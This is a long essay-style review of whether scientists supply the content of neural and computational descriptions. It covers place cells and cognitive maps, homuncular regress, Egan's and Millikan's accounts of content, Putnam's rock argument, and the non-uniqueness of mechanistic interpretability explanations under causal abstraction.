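The largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,698 participants reported in Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), suggests a broader explanation. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. The circular answer was that crushing them can result in visible light. With jargon added, it was that charged leptons collide and release the light as electromagnetic waves. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by an average of 0.68 points. It made no detectable difference to satisfaction with complete explanations, which went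 through every step from cause to effect. Replacing plain words with jargon in complete explanations lowered satisfaction.

People could tell that the plain circular explanations had gaps. When there was jargon, they assumed that it filled the gaps, even if the researchers had invented it, as with "dryholysis". Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, without making them more satisfying, so respect for experts can't be the main reason it helped the circular ones. These results don't fit perfectly with those of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who found that neuroscience also improved the ratings of sound explanations. Perhaps their sound explanations were short enough to still have gaps.

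Cruz and Lombrozo also found that it helps to write your own explanation. They asked 512 people to rate circular explanations, write their own explanations of the same things, and then rate the originals again. Satisfaction with the explanations that contained jargon dropped by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with those without jargon rose slightly. When people who wrote good-quality explanations answered questions they had first seen explained with jargon, only 22% of their answers contained any. But the 421 new participants who rated these answers preferred the ones with jargon.

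## Finding out where the content comes from

To study a cell in a rat's hippocampus, an experimenter typically lets the rat wander around a box while a camera tracks it and an electrode records the cell. The experimenter then marks on a plan of the box where the rat was each time the cell fired. If the marks cluster in one corner, the cell is a *place cell*, a type that John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described in 1971. The experimenter will probably report that the cell carries information about location, or that it represents that corner.

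Critics think the experimenter supplied this content. The experimenter chose to track location, drew the plan and compared it with the firing, and nobody has yet shown that anything in the rat makes the same comparison. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, give the example of a brick in an outside wall. Its temperature and dampness vary with the weather, so someone could learn about the weather by measuring the brick, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather. The plan of the box shows the same kind of correlation. Anyone who thinks that the cell represents something and the brick doesn't has to say what else is true of the cell.

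### A reader inside the head

One difference might be that the rat uses the cell's signal as a traveller uses a map. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats have a *cognitive map*, because they find their way as flexibly as if they knew what a map would show them. Thirty years later O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel placed this map in the hippocampus. But a map is useful only to something that can read it, and if something in the rat's brain can find its own position on a map and choose a route, it can already do everything we wanted to explain about the rat. Philosophers call such an inner agent a *homunculus*, or little man.

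The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described the general difficulty in 1949. If people could act intelligently only after thinking intelligently about what to do, they could never begin, because that thinking is itself something they do and would require earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. In the same way, a map-reader in the rat's head would need a map-reader in its own head. Fred Dretske compared this in 1994 to a recipe for cake that lists a cake among its ingredients. The recipe can't include one, "not even a small cake."

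Guest and Martin, who take their title from Dretske's remark, argue that researchers use "cognitive map" both for what needs explaining and for what explains it. In some papers the term means an ability, such as returning to a goal from an unfamiliar direction, and in others it means the internal representation that guides navigation and so causes that ability. It can also mean whatever the hippocampus contains. A reader who doesn't notice the switch may accept that rats find their way because they have a cognitive map, even when "cognitive map" only means their ability to find their way. The behaviourist Edwin Guthrie made a similar objection to Tolman's theory in 1935, when he complained that charts do not control the movements of a ship.

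Guest and Martin also deny that place cells can explain the map, because place cells themselves still need explaining. This rule is too strict. Biophysicists explained the nerve pulse by channels long before they could explain how channels open. An explanation can rely on something unexplained if it differs from what we set out to explain, as place cells differ from the ability to navigate. Place cells fall short because a list of where each cell fires doesn't explain how the firing leads the rat to turn left. Guest and Martin cite a 2017 review in which Russell Epstein and colleagues say that a useful cognitive map needs a way to line up its coordinates with landmarks the animal can perceive, and a way to plan a route. Guest and Martin think researchers have found neither.

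### Repaying the loan

In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that a theorist who calls something in the brain a signal or a message takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message is useless unless something understands it. The loan is acceptable as long as the theorist eventually replaces whatever understands the message with parts that understand nothing.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, sets out three conditions that Dennett, William Lycan and others place on such explanations. The inner agents must do something different from what the whole does, each of their jobs must be simpler, and the theorist must keep dividing those jobs until the remaining parts need no intelligence. Lycan imagines a team whose members are each more specialised and less talented than the person they make up.

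A made-up example shows how this could work for a map. Suppose a rat's brain contains one unit for each patch of floor, with links between the units for neighbouring patches. The unit for the patch with food holds the number 0, and all the others start with a very large number. Each of the other units repeatedly replaces its number with one more than the smallest number among its neighbours. Soon the units next to the food hold 1, the units beyond them hold 2, and so on around any walls. The rat can then reach the food by a shortest route if it keeps stepping to the neighbouring patch with the lowest number.

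Each unit works without any understanding of routes, and an engineer could build it from simple switches, so the example explains planning without assuming a part that already understands how to plan. We would still have to explain how the links came to match the floor and how the rat's brain selects the unit for the patch the rat is standing on.

According to Guest and Martin, Dennett thought that if a program works, we can be certain it contains no homunculi. They disagree, because a program can work by relying on intelligence that its makers put in. AI developers often train their systems on examples that people have labelled. A program may also work only on small problems. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has pointed out that many models assume people do calculations nobody could finish. Suppose a theory holds that a rat plans a tour of its feeding places by comparing every possible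 order. Five places can be visited in only 120 orders, so a demonstration would run instantly. Twenty places can be visited in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking a billion per second would take 77 years. If real rats plan such tours easily, either they use another method or something intelligent has already ruled out most of the orders. Guest and Martin count this as another form of Ryle's regress.

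Figdor thinks the ban on giving parts the same abilities as the whole is a mistake. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds this circular. Her psychological example is a theory of learning that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed in 1981 for both groups of neurons and whole animals. In models of this type, something that expects a reward of 0.2 and receives 1 raises its expectation by a fixed fraction of the difference. If the fraction is a tenth, the new expectation is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. A dog and a cluster of its neurons can both "expect" food in this sense.

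Figdor argues that repeating a word does no harm when scientists have an independent standard for applying it, as physicists have equations for rotation. This seems right, and it improves on Lycan's rule. Someone who says that a rat remembers because its cells remember hasn't necessarily argued in a circle, but still needs to explain what a cell does when it remembers.

### Information for the experimenter

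De-Wit and colleagues distinguish between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers of information, and the same distinction applies to the plan of the box. They use encryption to show how much depends on the receiver. Suppose a sender adds a secret random digit, 0 or 1, to each digit of a binary message and writes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If the secret digits, called the key, are 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. If all four-digit messages were equally likely beforehand, 1101 carries no information about the message for anyone without the key, but all four bits for a receiver who has it.

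An experimenter can be in the position of the receiver with the key. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex that fire when an animal sees an edge, and many people have concluded that these cells represent edges. De-Wit and colleagues list other possibilities. The cells might be filters whose responses only sometimes resemble edge detection. Some of them might signal that a line has stopped where other brain areas had predicted it would continue. Showing the animal more edges won't reveal which description is right. De-Wit and colleagues want researchers to find out which differences in the cells' firing affect the brain areas that receive their output.

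The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the whole idea of a neural code. He argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that what neurons supposedly encode depends on details of the experiment that their spikes don't carry. Suppose a cell fires more for sounds further to the right and for louder sounds. If the experimenter keeps the loudness constant, the number of spikes shows where a sound came from. Outside the laboratory, twenty spikes could mean a quiet sound on the far right or a loud one straight ahead, so the experimenter can read the direction from the spikes only by already knowing the loudness.

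In *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to his critics, Brette discusses an example that two of them raised. Cells in the heart fire faster when an animal runs faster, yet nobody says that the heart encodes running speed. The critics said that describing the heart this way would be unreasonable, and Brette asks why it is less reasonable than describing the brain this way.

Brette thinks de-Wit and colleagues don't go far enough. They ask what the rest of the brain can decode, but decoding a message means turning it back into its original form. An experimenter does this when working out a rat's position from its spikes. The rat's brain instead turns spikes into more spikes and eventually into movements, which change what the rat senses next. Brette calls the usual picture bureaucratic because it has neurons passing paperwork along a chain of command. He accepts that this picture fits a few cases,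 such as the optic nerve, where a limited number of fibres connect the eye to the brain.

Brette is right about the word "decode", but de-Wit and colleagues don't need it. They only need to ask which features of a signal change what the next area does, and an area can respond to a signal without translating it. The units in the map example are a counterexample to Brette's other argument, that codes always need a reader and so lead to a regress. Each unit uses its neighbours' numbers without understanding them.

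### Content as a gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan accepts that theorists supply everyday content and thinks they are entitled to. She starts with what it takes for a device to add. Its physical states must correspond to numbers, and going into the states for any two numbers must cause it to go into the state for their sum. The states are vehicles, and a theorist's interpretation scheme assigns numbers to them.

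One of her examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for things. According to this theory, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the object, subtracts the first from the second, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a reference point and 20 ahead of it, and a cup is 25 to the right and 40 ahead. Subtracting shows that the hand has to move 15 centimetres to the right and 20 ahead.

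Egan points out that a sailor could find buried treasure by the same calculation. If the ship is 10 kilometres east and 20 north of its home port, and the treasure is 25 east and 40 north, the ship has to go 15 east and 20 north. To specify the calculation, the theory of reaching therefore needs only *mathematical content*, meaning that some states stand for two quantities and another stands for their difference. Egan calls everyday meanings such as "hand" and "cup" *cognitive content*, and theorists add them to show how the calculation helps someone pick up a cup.

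Egan divides an account of such an ability into two parts. The *theory proper* specifies the mathematical function the system computes, and the vehicles and steps it uses to compute it. It also includes facts about the surroundings, for example that sudden changes of brightness in an image usually occur at the boundaries of objects. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the person succeeds, though other philosophers doubt that a mathematical function explains much without the parts that compute it. The second part, which she calls an *intentional gloss*, describes the vehicles as representing hands, cups or edges. It helps people follow what the system is doing and connect the theory with the ability they were curious about.

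To show that the gloss depends on its audience, Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps its owner to see. A textbook for readers on Earth would say that the mechanism represents edges. To sell one edition on both planets, the author would have to say that it represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. The mechanism would be the same and the new edition would be no less accurate, but readers would find it much harder to use.

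Theorists still can't assign any content they like. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), Egan writes that nobody could justify interpreting a brain's states as stock prices unless those states followed the market. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability in question. But she thinks these facts leave several contents possible, and that a theorist's interests decide among them. For example, frogs flick out their tongues at small dark moving things, which in a pond are usually flies. An ecologist might say that a state in the frog's brain represents a fly, while someone studying the frog's visual system might prefer "small dark moving thing".

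Egan can also make sense of mistakes. When someone in dim light mistakes a shadow for the edge of a step, the visual system carries out its usual calculation correctly, but in these conditions the calculation doesn't help the person see what is there. We call this misrepresentation because we judge the system by what we think it is for.

Michael Rescorla objects that some successful theories of perception cannot do without everyday content. These theories treat perception as estimating properties, such as an object's shape, from uncertain evidence, and they identify mental states by the shapes those states estimate. Egan replies that such theories don't yet specify any vehicles, so nobody can tell whether content will still be essential once they do. Her description of the unfinished theories is fair, but it doesn't show that content will be inessential to the finished ones.

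### Content fixed by use

Ruth Millikan, Nicholas Shea and Rosa Cao are realists about content. They hold that a signal's content depends on how other parts of the system use it and on the history that preserved this use, so theorists can discover the content or be wrong about it.

Millikan's best-known example is the dance by which a honeybee directs others to nectar. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly off in the corresponding direction. Bees kept this arrangement over many generations because it often led them to food. The dance represents nectar as being in the direction that corresponds to it, because that is where nectar has to be for the arrangement to work as it did in the past. A dance that sends bees to an empty field is mistaken even if no biologist is watching. The bees don't have to understand the dance in the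 way a person understands a map, so the account doesn't need a homunculus.

Biologists already reason this way about organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. That function doesn't depend on what interests cardiologists. Shea applies the same reasoning to behaviour that an animal learns during its lifetime and keeps because it is rewarded. He then asks which relation between the internal states and the world explains why the behaviour succeeds.

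This gives the realists an answer about the brick. Its dampness follows the weather, but nothing in the wall uses the dampness to cope with the weather, and no past success preserved such a use. They can also answer Brette's question about the heart. Its cells make the muscle contract, and the contractions help supply the body with blood. The correlation between heart rate and running speed is useful only to an observer, unless something uses the rate as a sign of how fast the animal is moving.

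Egan's main objection is that history doesn't determine a single content. She notes that philosophers who take this approach have variously said that the state in the frog's brain represents flies, frog food or small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third, though its behaviour is the same on all three. A follower of Millikan would choose food, because catching small dark things helped frogs only when the things were nourishing. Egan replies that this choice suits someone asking why frogs have the state, but may not suit someone asking how the frog's eyes and brain work now.

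Despite this dispute, the two sides agree on a good deal. All three interpretations describe the same events in the pond, and both sides would reject one that had nothing to do with what frogs catch. In the frog's case, scientists have so little choice of interpretation that it would be misleading to say they supplied the content.

Realism doesn't guarantee that neuroscientists are right about what a cell represents, either. Cao has argued that the receiver of a neuron's signal is usually another neuron, which deals with chemicals and electrical pulses, not flies or corners. She thinks there is at best a weak case that signals between single neurons are about the outside world, and that a receiver of such content would have to be something more like the whole animal. If she is right, "this cell represents the north-east corner" could be false even though the rat knows where it is.

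### Two accounts of a lost rat

William Bechtel uses place cells to argue against Egan. He points out that neuroscientists try to determine what cells represent, and that their first answers guide later research. Once they took some cells to represent places, they studied how the brain uses these cells in navigation and found others that respond to head direction, boundaries and regularly spaced locations. Egan agrees that this helped, and says that an ascription of content can serve as a "temporary placeholder" for a theory nobody has developed yet. But she thinks the real achievement is to specify what makes the cells fire and how their firing affects behaviour, and that saying they represent places then adds nothing of theoretical importance.

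Suppose a rat is at the west end of a corridor, but the cells that usually fire at the east end become active. The rat turns left, which would take it to its food from the east end but leads nowhere from the west end. Egan can explain this by the cells' effect on the turn and the layout of the corridor. A realist would say that the rat turned left because its brain misrepresented where it was, but this adds little to the explanation when only one rat is considered.

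It adds more when we consider many rats. Neighbouring place cells don't generally respond to neighbouring places, so experimenters can't find "the cells for the east end" at the same spot in every brain. Different cells might cause the wrong turn in each rat, but they share a connection with the east end. A realist can therefore state a generalisation about mistaken rats that a list of cells would miss. Egan could answer that the cells also occupy the same position in the same calculation. This answer is good enough only if we can describe that position without mentioning places, and nobody has shown that we can do so for navigation.

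Calling hippocampal cells a map is a stronger claim than calling them place cells. A map contains relations between places, such as which ones are adjacent, and a collection of place cells might not. In the made-up example, the links between units carried these relations, and the rat relied on them to get around walls. Shea argues that cells in a real hippocampus could form a map in this way if their pattern of activating one another matched the layout of the surroundings and the brain used that match to plan routes. On Egan's view, the same findings would be part of the theory proper, and "map" would be a convenient word for them. On either view, we need evidence of how the brain uses the cells, and the correlation with location doesn't provide it.

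The correlation may even be misleading about what the cells respond to. Many place cells respond to things other than position, and some fire in several places. An experimenter who records only the rat's position will describe the cells in terms of position, whatever else they respond to. The charge that scientists import the content seems justified here, and recording more than one variable would help to answer it.

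Guest and Martin ask each researcher to decide what the term "cognitive map" refers to, but they don't insist on dropping it. If it means only that a rat looks as if it is reading a map, it describes behaviour and needs no further defence. If it names an ability, the researcher should say how that ability differs from navigation or memory. If it is a theory, the researcher has to specify the vehicles and what the brain does with them.

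### What researchers call a representation

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation, but the scientists who use the word might still have a clear standard. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this with a survey. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers remained in the analysis after exclusions.

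Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which researchers recorded activity in a brain area while showing people pictures, mostly of faces and houses. They then rated six statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three described the brain activity as representing the pictures, being about them or identifying them. Two used the causal terms "responds to" and "processes", and one described the activity as carrying information about the pictures.

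Each of the first three studies compared two versions of a story:

| What differed between the versions | Effect on agreement with "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area | Almost none |
| The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
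| The story mentioned only the correlation, or also showed that the area belonged to a larger network | None detected |

Neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain activity responded to the pictures, processed them and carried information about them. On "represents", their average answer in the first study was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the later studies showed similar uncertainty. The answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a very large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations.

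In the fourth study, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the brain had misrepresented the house or made any other kind of mistake, while philosophers were less reluctant to call it a mistake. The response might have seemed an obvious error, since most philosophers who write about representation hold that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

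Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably imprecise, and that scientists should either sharpen it or do without it. The results fit the suspicion that "represents" often means little more than "responds to". They also show that the realists' theory doesn't describe how most of these scientists use the word, since evidence of a larger network made no detectable difference. But the stories were a weak test of this. Neuroscientists know that every brain area is connected to others, so they may have assumed a network even when the story didn't mention one. They could also reasonably treat a single response to a house as noise.

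The sample was also too small to compare specialities within a discipline, and over 85% of the neuroscientists and psychologists in it worked in the United States. An average answer in the middle of the scale can mean that people are unsure what a representation is, or that they know but think a short story doesn't give them enough information to answer. Baker's *Commentary on Favela and Machery* questions whether they should call the wide use of a word "mainstream representationalism" when it is unclear what its users are committed to. This uncertainty makes it harder to interpret the large majority who said that cognition involves representations.

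Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, accepts its findings but not its conclusion. He argues that scientists use some concepts for purposes other than sorting things into kinds. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and if a survey asked them whether traffic *is* a fluid, their puzzled answers would not show whether the models work. "Representation" might be useful in the same way, by suggesting which models to try. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, observes that the lack of an agreed definition has not delayed research on place cells.

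Richmond claims only that the survey can't show that the concept isn't useful, not that it is. He suggests experiments on what people can do with a description, such as which predictions they make from it. For example, researchers could tell one group of neuroscientists that a cell represents the north-east corner and another that it fires there, and see whether the first group makes better predictions about where the rat will go.

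## Checking that the description could have been false

A description that fits every system doesn't explain any of them. If a neuroscientist reports that a rat's hippocampus computes the shortest route to food, we learn something only if most other things, such as the rat's liver or a stone in its cage, don't compute that route. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, even a stone, runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, a claim that an ordinary object runs one of these programs could never have been false.

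### A rock that runs a program

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and each follows the other. Over four steps, it goes through the states A, B, A, B.

A rock in the morning sun keeps warming up, so its complete physical states at four successive moments, p1, p2, p3 and p4, all differ. (Putnam argued that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total state twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.) If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the automaton. If we instead define A as "p1 or p4", B as p2 and C as p3, it has also run one that goes through A, B, C, A. The same method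 works for a longer program if we use more moments.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to a system rather than a physical fact about it. This goes further than the claim that scientists supply the content of brain states. Egan, for example, treats only everyday content as a gloss, whereas on Searle's view the observer supplies the calculation as well.

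Putnam's definitions have the same weakness as the chemists' use of phlogiston, because he can write them only after seeing what the rock did. Knowing that the automaton's next state is A doesn't help us predict the rock's temperature a minute later, because we will add whatever state the rock enters next to the definition of A.

### Steps that did not happen

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules in circumstances that did not arise. The rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun after p1, the rock might never have reached p2, and then A would not have led to B. An automaton may also have rules for states that it doesn't enter on a given run, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

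Chalmers then shows a weakness in this reply. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, which keeps ticking whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can label the combinations of tick and dial setting so that the rock goes through states A, B, A, B with the dial at 1 and would have gone through C, D and so on with the dial at 2. Every rule then holds, even for runs that never took place. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed path.

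Adding inputs makes the description harder to satisfy, because the next state then depends on what the system receives. But a system that records all its inputs can still satisfy it, since we can label each possible record with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. For example, suppose a program works out whether each number it receives is prime but always outputs 0. A device that always outputs 0 would count as running this program if we attached a recorder and a dial to it. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

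In most real computations, a state consists of many components, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and each changes according to a rule that depends on the others. Chalmers's solution is to require each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the rules specify. Very few physical systems meet this condition for a given complex program.

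Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited period every open system still goes through the same sequence of states as the program does on one run. That may matter for whether running a program could make something conscious, since it would be odd if events that never happened affected experience. It matters much less for explanation, because when we ask how a rat finds its food, we also want to know what it would have done if the food had been somewhere else.

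Piccinini answers Putnam and Searle with a mechanistic account, under which something is a computer only if its parts have the *function* of computing. A rock's parts have no such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that this account also allows for mistakes. If a calculator with a loose wire answers 5 to 2 + 2, it has miscalculated. Under an account based only on causes, it would have correctly computed something else.

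In 2024 Piccinini and Neal Anderson proposed a further test that doesn't mention functions. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. If you know the automaton is in state A, you know only that B comes next, but the rock's temperature also tells you whether this is the first A or the second, so the rock fails. A commentator on The Brains Blog was surprised that Piccinini had moved away from the mechanistic account he had defended for years, but the new test identifies the flaw in "p1 or p3" more exactly. The rock's temperature already contained all the information about the sequence, and the labels only discarded some of it.

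### One device, two gates

These replies deal with the rock, but an ambiguity remains even in devices that engineers build to compute. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
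| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the circuit is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit behaves reliably, has separate parts and was built to compute, so none of the conditions above favours one description over the other.

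This is less of a problem than the rock. Suppose the inputs come from a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, and a high voltage means danger. One engineer says the alarm goes off only if both sensors report danger. Another says it stays silent if either sensor reports no danger. They are describing the same alarm and would make the same predictions about it.

The two descriptions also rule out a lot. There are sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output. Even if we could choose the meaning of "high" separately for each of the three wires, we could describe the circuit as only eight of them. No choice would make it an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The claim that it is an AND gate could therefore have been false, as long as we can choose only what "high" means on each wire. With more freedom, we could make the circuit fit more gates, and the claim would tell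 us less.

### Matching a network with an algorithm

AI researchers face the same problem when they claim that a trained network has learned a particular algorithm. Many use *causal abstraction*, a formal relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents causal abstraction as a more exact version of the view, shared by Chalmers, that a system runs a program if its causes and effects mirror the program's steps.

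The main example comes from psychology. A person sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect. The answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs, as with two circles and two squares, or within neither, as with a circle and a square followed by a star and a cross. The answer is "no" if the objects match within only one pair, as with two circles followed by a star and a cross.

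The researcher starts with an *algorithm*, a hypothesis about the steps the system follows. Here the algorithm might be to check whether the first two objects are the same, check whether the last two are the same, and answer "yes" if the two results match.

An *alignment map* connects the algorithm's intermediate decisions with activations in the network. Such a map is easy to make for a tiny network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe. Each object is represented by 0 or 1. For the first pair of objects, one unit subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units are at 0 if the objects are the same, and one is at 1 if they differ. Two more units compare the last pair in this way. The network answers "yes" if the two pairs of units have the same total. The map therefore assigns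 "same" to the last pair when both of its units are at 0.

The researcher tests the map with an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, which involves running the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copying some activations from the source run into the base run. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the last doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source, 0, 1, 1, 1, the last pair matches. If we replace the algorithm's decision about the last pair in the base with its decision from the source, both decisions are "same" and the answer becomes "yes". In the network, the units for the last pair are at 0 and 1 in the base run and at 0 and 0 in the source run. Copying the two zeros from the source run into the base run makes both totals 0, and the network's output also changes to "yes".

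*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing on a yes-or-no task scores about 50%, and a perfect match scores 100%.

In trained networks, a single decision usually affects many units, and each unit takes part in many decisions. The alignment map therefore has to redescribe the activations before the swap. If two units are at 5 and 3, for example, the map could describe them by their sum, 8, and their difference, 2. Raising the sum to 10 while keeping the difference at 2 changes the units to 6 and 4. The map has to be reversible, but it can be as simple as this or extremely complicated. In *distributed alignment search*, the standard method, a computer adjusts the map until the swaps produce the same answers as the algorithm. Geiger and other colleagues found that a network trained on the task with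 pairs matched the algorithm above when they rotated its activations in this way, but not when they assigned whole units to each decision.

### When the map can be anything

A computer that can choose the map is in a similar position to Putnam when he chose his definitions of A and B. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm for its task perfectly. They needed five assumptions:

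- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with finite texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues showed that if we ignore rounding, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training.

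Roughly, the result holds because each layer still contains the whole input. A sufficiently complex map can work out the input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and translate the result back into activations that produce that answer. The map therefore supplies the computation, much as the labels did for Chalmers's device with a recorder. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it holds under the causal conditions that philosophers added to block the original.

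Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this happens in practice. They trained small networks on the task with pairs. They then compared linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, with nonlinear maps, which were neural networks themselves. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the two decisions were no longer separate there. The drop disappeared when they used nonlinear maps. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

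They found the same with language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then selects one. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet before training, when none of the models could do it, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on all of them. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

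However, maps trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. In the task with pairs, no map did much better than chance with an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, probably because the maps were not powerful enough.

Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem, but the analysis would then miss anything a network stores non-linearly. In a study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, small networks that had learned to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction in their activations and its position in the sequence as a magnitude along that direction. When the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no linear map could separate them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers need to know how a network stores information to choose a suitable map, but that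 is part of what they were hoping to find out.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without complicated maps, a network can have far too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. Simpler gates can be combined to do this in several ways. For example, they can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively.

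They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted, and found 85. Interpreting each circuit's units as logic gates gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches, they found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They had decided in advance to exclude interpretations that merely swap 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR doesn't explain these numbers.

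A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.7 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.8 as 1, the unit is an AND gate. With a cut-off of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a cut-off of 0.2 it is an OR gate.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one such match.

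These totals probably overstate the problem for larger systems. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances for an interpretation to be wrong. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. Deleting the rest of a network also tests only what a circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it contributes when the whole network is running. Some of the 85 circuits may be backups for one another, in which case the right description would mention more than one of them. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

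They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions, and nobody asks which one is the true description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that each network does have one true explanation. They require an explanation to be falsifiable and to match the network's activations at every layer, not just its outputs. This standard is stricter than the one for circuits, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation is unique, because someone still has to decide how its steps translate into activations, and the 159 matches passed a test of intermediate steps.

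### Does it work on new cases?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a serious problem. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map connects it to, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But most of these descriptions, though true, explain very little. We usually want to know how a system will behave in cases we haven't examined, and a map fitted to a fixed list of inputs doesn't help with that.

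Suppose a child has learned the task with pairs using shapes and faces. If she decides whether each pair matches and then compares the decisions, she should also be able to do the task with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, we were wrong about her method, or at least about how general it is. Mendel's theory of factors passed a similar test when it correctly predicted the next generation of peas, but the map failed one because it did not work on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to find an algorithm's variables in language models and could then predict how the models would do on variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

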